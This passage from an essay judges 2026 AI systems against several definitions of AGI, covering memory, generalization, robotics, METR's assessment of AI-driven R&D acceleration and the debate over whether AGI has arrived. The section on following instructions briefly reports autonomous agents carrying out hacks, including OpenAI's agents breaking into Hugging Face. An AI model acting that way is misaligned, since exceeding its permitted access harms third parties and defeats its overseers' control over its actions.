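GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can adapt to a new situation within one session, but not whether it will do any better in the next one. Khoja and Hiscott described the models of 2025 as "frozen" once their training ended. In August 2026, Akinrele and colleagues still listed the lack of lasting memory among the main gaps in AI systems, though some of the studies they cite tested much older models.

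An agent can use notes to carry facts from one session to the next, but its model doesn't get better at programming by fixing a hundred bugs unless the developer retrains it on that experience. The table therefore lists adaptation as partly met and continuous self-improvement as unmet.

It is also unclear how far the models' mathematical ability carries over to other work. OpenAI's model solved problems in fields from algebra to probability, which is impressive generalization, but within one subject. Understanding AI raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, takes the opposite view in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He thinks models already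 have enough raw intelligence for almost every field, and that a lack of context and practical know-how held them back.

Both explanations are consistent with a model failing more than half of its freelance projects. Researchers could distinguish between them by giving the model everything an experienced freelancer knows about the client, the software and the usual standards. If Wang is right, the model should then succeed at most of the projects it had failed.

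### Tools, teammates and robots

Agents can make their own tools by writing new programs whenever a job needs them. Keeping and improving those programs is harder, because an agent can reuse an old script only if its harness saved it. Feng and colleagues wanted an AGI to build tools without a human-designed framework, so current agents only partly meet this criterion.

The Riemann proof is a good example of collaboration between a person and an AI. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Smooth collaboration should also include explaining the result to colleagues, and that part went badly. The evidence for collaboration among AI agents is weaker still, since adding helper agents made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's results.

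Social intelligence is harder to judge. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, people in a Turing test reported in March 2025 judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be. The test shows that a model can sound human, but not whether it notices that someone is upset or responds in a way that helps. The criterion doesn't specify either ability.

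None of the 17 criteria mentions robots, although the physical world makes up a third of the framework's interface dimension. After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training. Critics answered that driverless taxis already carry passengers, and that a 17-year-old has already spent 17 years learning about the world.

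These remarks come from social media and are not measurements, but Feng and colleagues' transport example helps to interpret them. At Level 1, vehicles work in controlled settings or need a person in an emergency. At Level 2, cars handle complex roads easily and people are completely free of driving. Driverless taxis that serve only some areas fall between the two levels. Current AI would therefore be much further from AGI under a definition that includes the physical world than under one that leaves it out.

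### How far AI improves itself

Self-improvement is the milestone for Level 3, and the best evidence on it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and conducted about 15 interviews. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to findings quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

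METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate of AI's share as 80%. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them and has made few contributions fully autonomously so far. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

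Employees' own estimates are much higher. Those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because staff answered informal polls with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

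A simple calculation shows how a large gain can shrink. Suppose that writing code takes 60% of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster. The same project then takes

0.4 + 0.6/8 = 0.475

of the original time, so the researcher works only about 2.1 times as fast. The real figures are less tidy. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. That assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

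METR's main figure has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the obstacles several times during the investigation.

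Current AI systems do not meet the criterion of evolving "without human intervention" as long as people choose the research goals, even if the acceleration is larger than METR thinks. They partly meet the criterion of automatic learning and deployment, because they now do much of the work between those choices.

The other system criteria concern ordinary engineering. Claude Code had delays and a memory bug in the spring of 2026, so even a leading service can fall short of "super stable". Whether a system is efficient depends on what it is compared with, which Feng and colleagues don't specify. Three hours of computing is very little for an open mathematical problem, but about $340 is a lot for a game that a person finishes in minutes.

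### Following instructions

AI meets the Level 1 criterion of accurate instruction-following most of the time, but there were serious exceptions in 2026. Autonomous agents carried out several high-profile hacks, including one that METR investigated, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such hacks also count against the Level 3 criterion of aligning with society's values.

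The instruction-following criterion can become harder to meet as agents become more capable. An agent with network access and hours to work can do damage before anyone notices that it misread a request, whereas a chatbot that makes the same mistake produces a bad paragraph. Each new kind of work also brings new instructions to misunderstand and new ways to get around them, although Feng and colleagues list instruction-following as an ability that AI masters at the first level and keeps.

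### No single level fits

Counting the verdicts by level shows how badly they fit the framework's order.

| Criteria first required at | Met | Partly met | Unmet | Too vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Level 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If a system must meet every criterion of a level, the best AI of 2026 hasn't reached even Level 1, where Feng and colleagues put GPT-4. If meeting some of the criteria is enough, it has reached Level 3. The written descriptions place it at Level 1, because the turning point for Level 2 is the ability to fully replace people in real-world tasks, which no system can do across most kinds of work. This is the most natural reading, but it puts GPT-4 at the same level as a model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

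Moving creativity and complex decisions to Level 2, where the text mentions them, would remove some of the disorder, because no Level 3 criterion would then be fully met. But two of the three Level 1 criteria would still be only partly met.

Ordered levels work only if each level depends on the one before, as algebra depends on addition. Creativity doesn't depend on fast servers or on obeying instructions, so a system can have it without them. The 17 separate verdicts show that AI is strong at solving problems people have set and weak at lasting learning, which a single level would not show.

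### Verdicts under the other definitions

Most of the other definitions don't give a clear verdict on current systems either.

| Definition | What would count as AGI | Latest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on ten abilities | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025; no scores for later models | Not met when last tested |
| Burnell and colleagues | No threshold | No published profiles of real systems on all ten faculties | None possible |
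| Legg and Hutter | No threshold | Nobody can calculate the exact score | None possible |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | Matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Strong results in several fields, but no agreed set of tasks | Open |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person | ARC-AGI-3: 99.9% in one harness, 62.7% in another | Not shown outside closed games |
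| METR's time horizon | No threshold | Probably above 16 hours on software tasks | None possible |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | 41.3% of freelance projects, with physical work left out | Probably not met |

A model could pass either test and still fail the other, and the two negative results have different causes. GPT-5 fell short on specific abilities, while current models don't meet the charter's standard because customers would reject much of their work for poor quality, whatever caused it.

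### The argument that AGI has already arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that current language models are already AGI. They define general intelligence as ability in many domains (breadth) and strong performance within them (depth). They compare machines with individual people, and argue that since nobody knows everything or can do every kind of cognitive work, a machine shouldn't have to either. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

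Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, as Johnson explains:

- Turing-test level, which takes basic literacy and adequate conversation
- expert level, which takes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning
- superhuman level, which takes revolutionary scientific discoveries

They thought AI systems had met the first two tiers and that the third was unnecessary, because very few people would meet it. The mathematical results of the following autumn are evidence that AI systems meet the third tier too, although a person played an important part in the Riemann proof.

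Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they reject the common requirements of a body and commercial success. They also don't disqualify a model for making false statements, since people have false memories and biases. They say autonomy raises questions of responsibility but isn't part of intelligence.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this confuses success on tests with the flexibility that AGI originally meant. Developers train models on tests or on data resembling them, and performance can drop when conditions change only slightly. Similar results can also come from different processes. In one experiment, language models often gave news sources the same final ratings as people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment and models to give confident verdicts.

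That experiment is useful because it turns a claim about hidden processes into an observable difference. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' appeal to history is less convincing. They cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of general intelligence, but Legg and Hutter judged intelligence by outward behavior alone, so their work doesn't support the view that judging intelligence also requires examining the mechanism.

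Part of the reply is also out of date. It dismissed early AI proofs partly because some of the problems were obscure and the methods recombined known techniques. The objection about obscurity does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Other points still hold, since models lack lasting goals of their own and people choose most of what the models work on.

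### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Two sides that disagree about whether a system is an AGI are arguing about facts if they would agree after seeing the same complete set of results. Otherwise, they are arguing about what "AGI" means.

More evidence should bring the two sides closer on three questions of fact: whether models cope with slightly altered conditions, whether mathematical ability carries over to planning or design, and whether AI will soon do research without people directing it. Researchers can answer the first with disguised tasks like those they built from SWE-bench.

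Other disputes are about definitions, so more evidence would not settle them. Chen and colleagues and their critics can agree that people set a model's goals and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because the critics' definition requires autonomous pursuit of goals. If a model scores zero on a memory test, someone who requires lasting memory would say it is not AGI, while someone who compares AI with individual people, who also have gaps in their abilities, could say it is. LeCun and Musk disagree partly about how good driverless cars are, but mostly about whether driving matters to a claim of superintelligence.

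*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to Chen and colleagues, traces the confusion to treating human-level intelligence as one thing. The term covers many intertwined abilities, so the answer to the question in Chen and colleagues' title may be yes in one sense and no in another. Gubrud's original definition covered both a system's knowledge and reasoning and the work it can take over, so the history of the term doesn't settle which sense is correct. The AI of late 2026 meets much of the first part of that definition but only some of the second.
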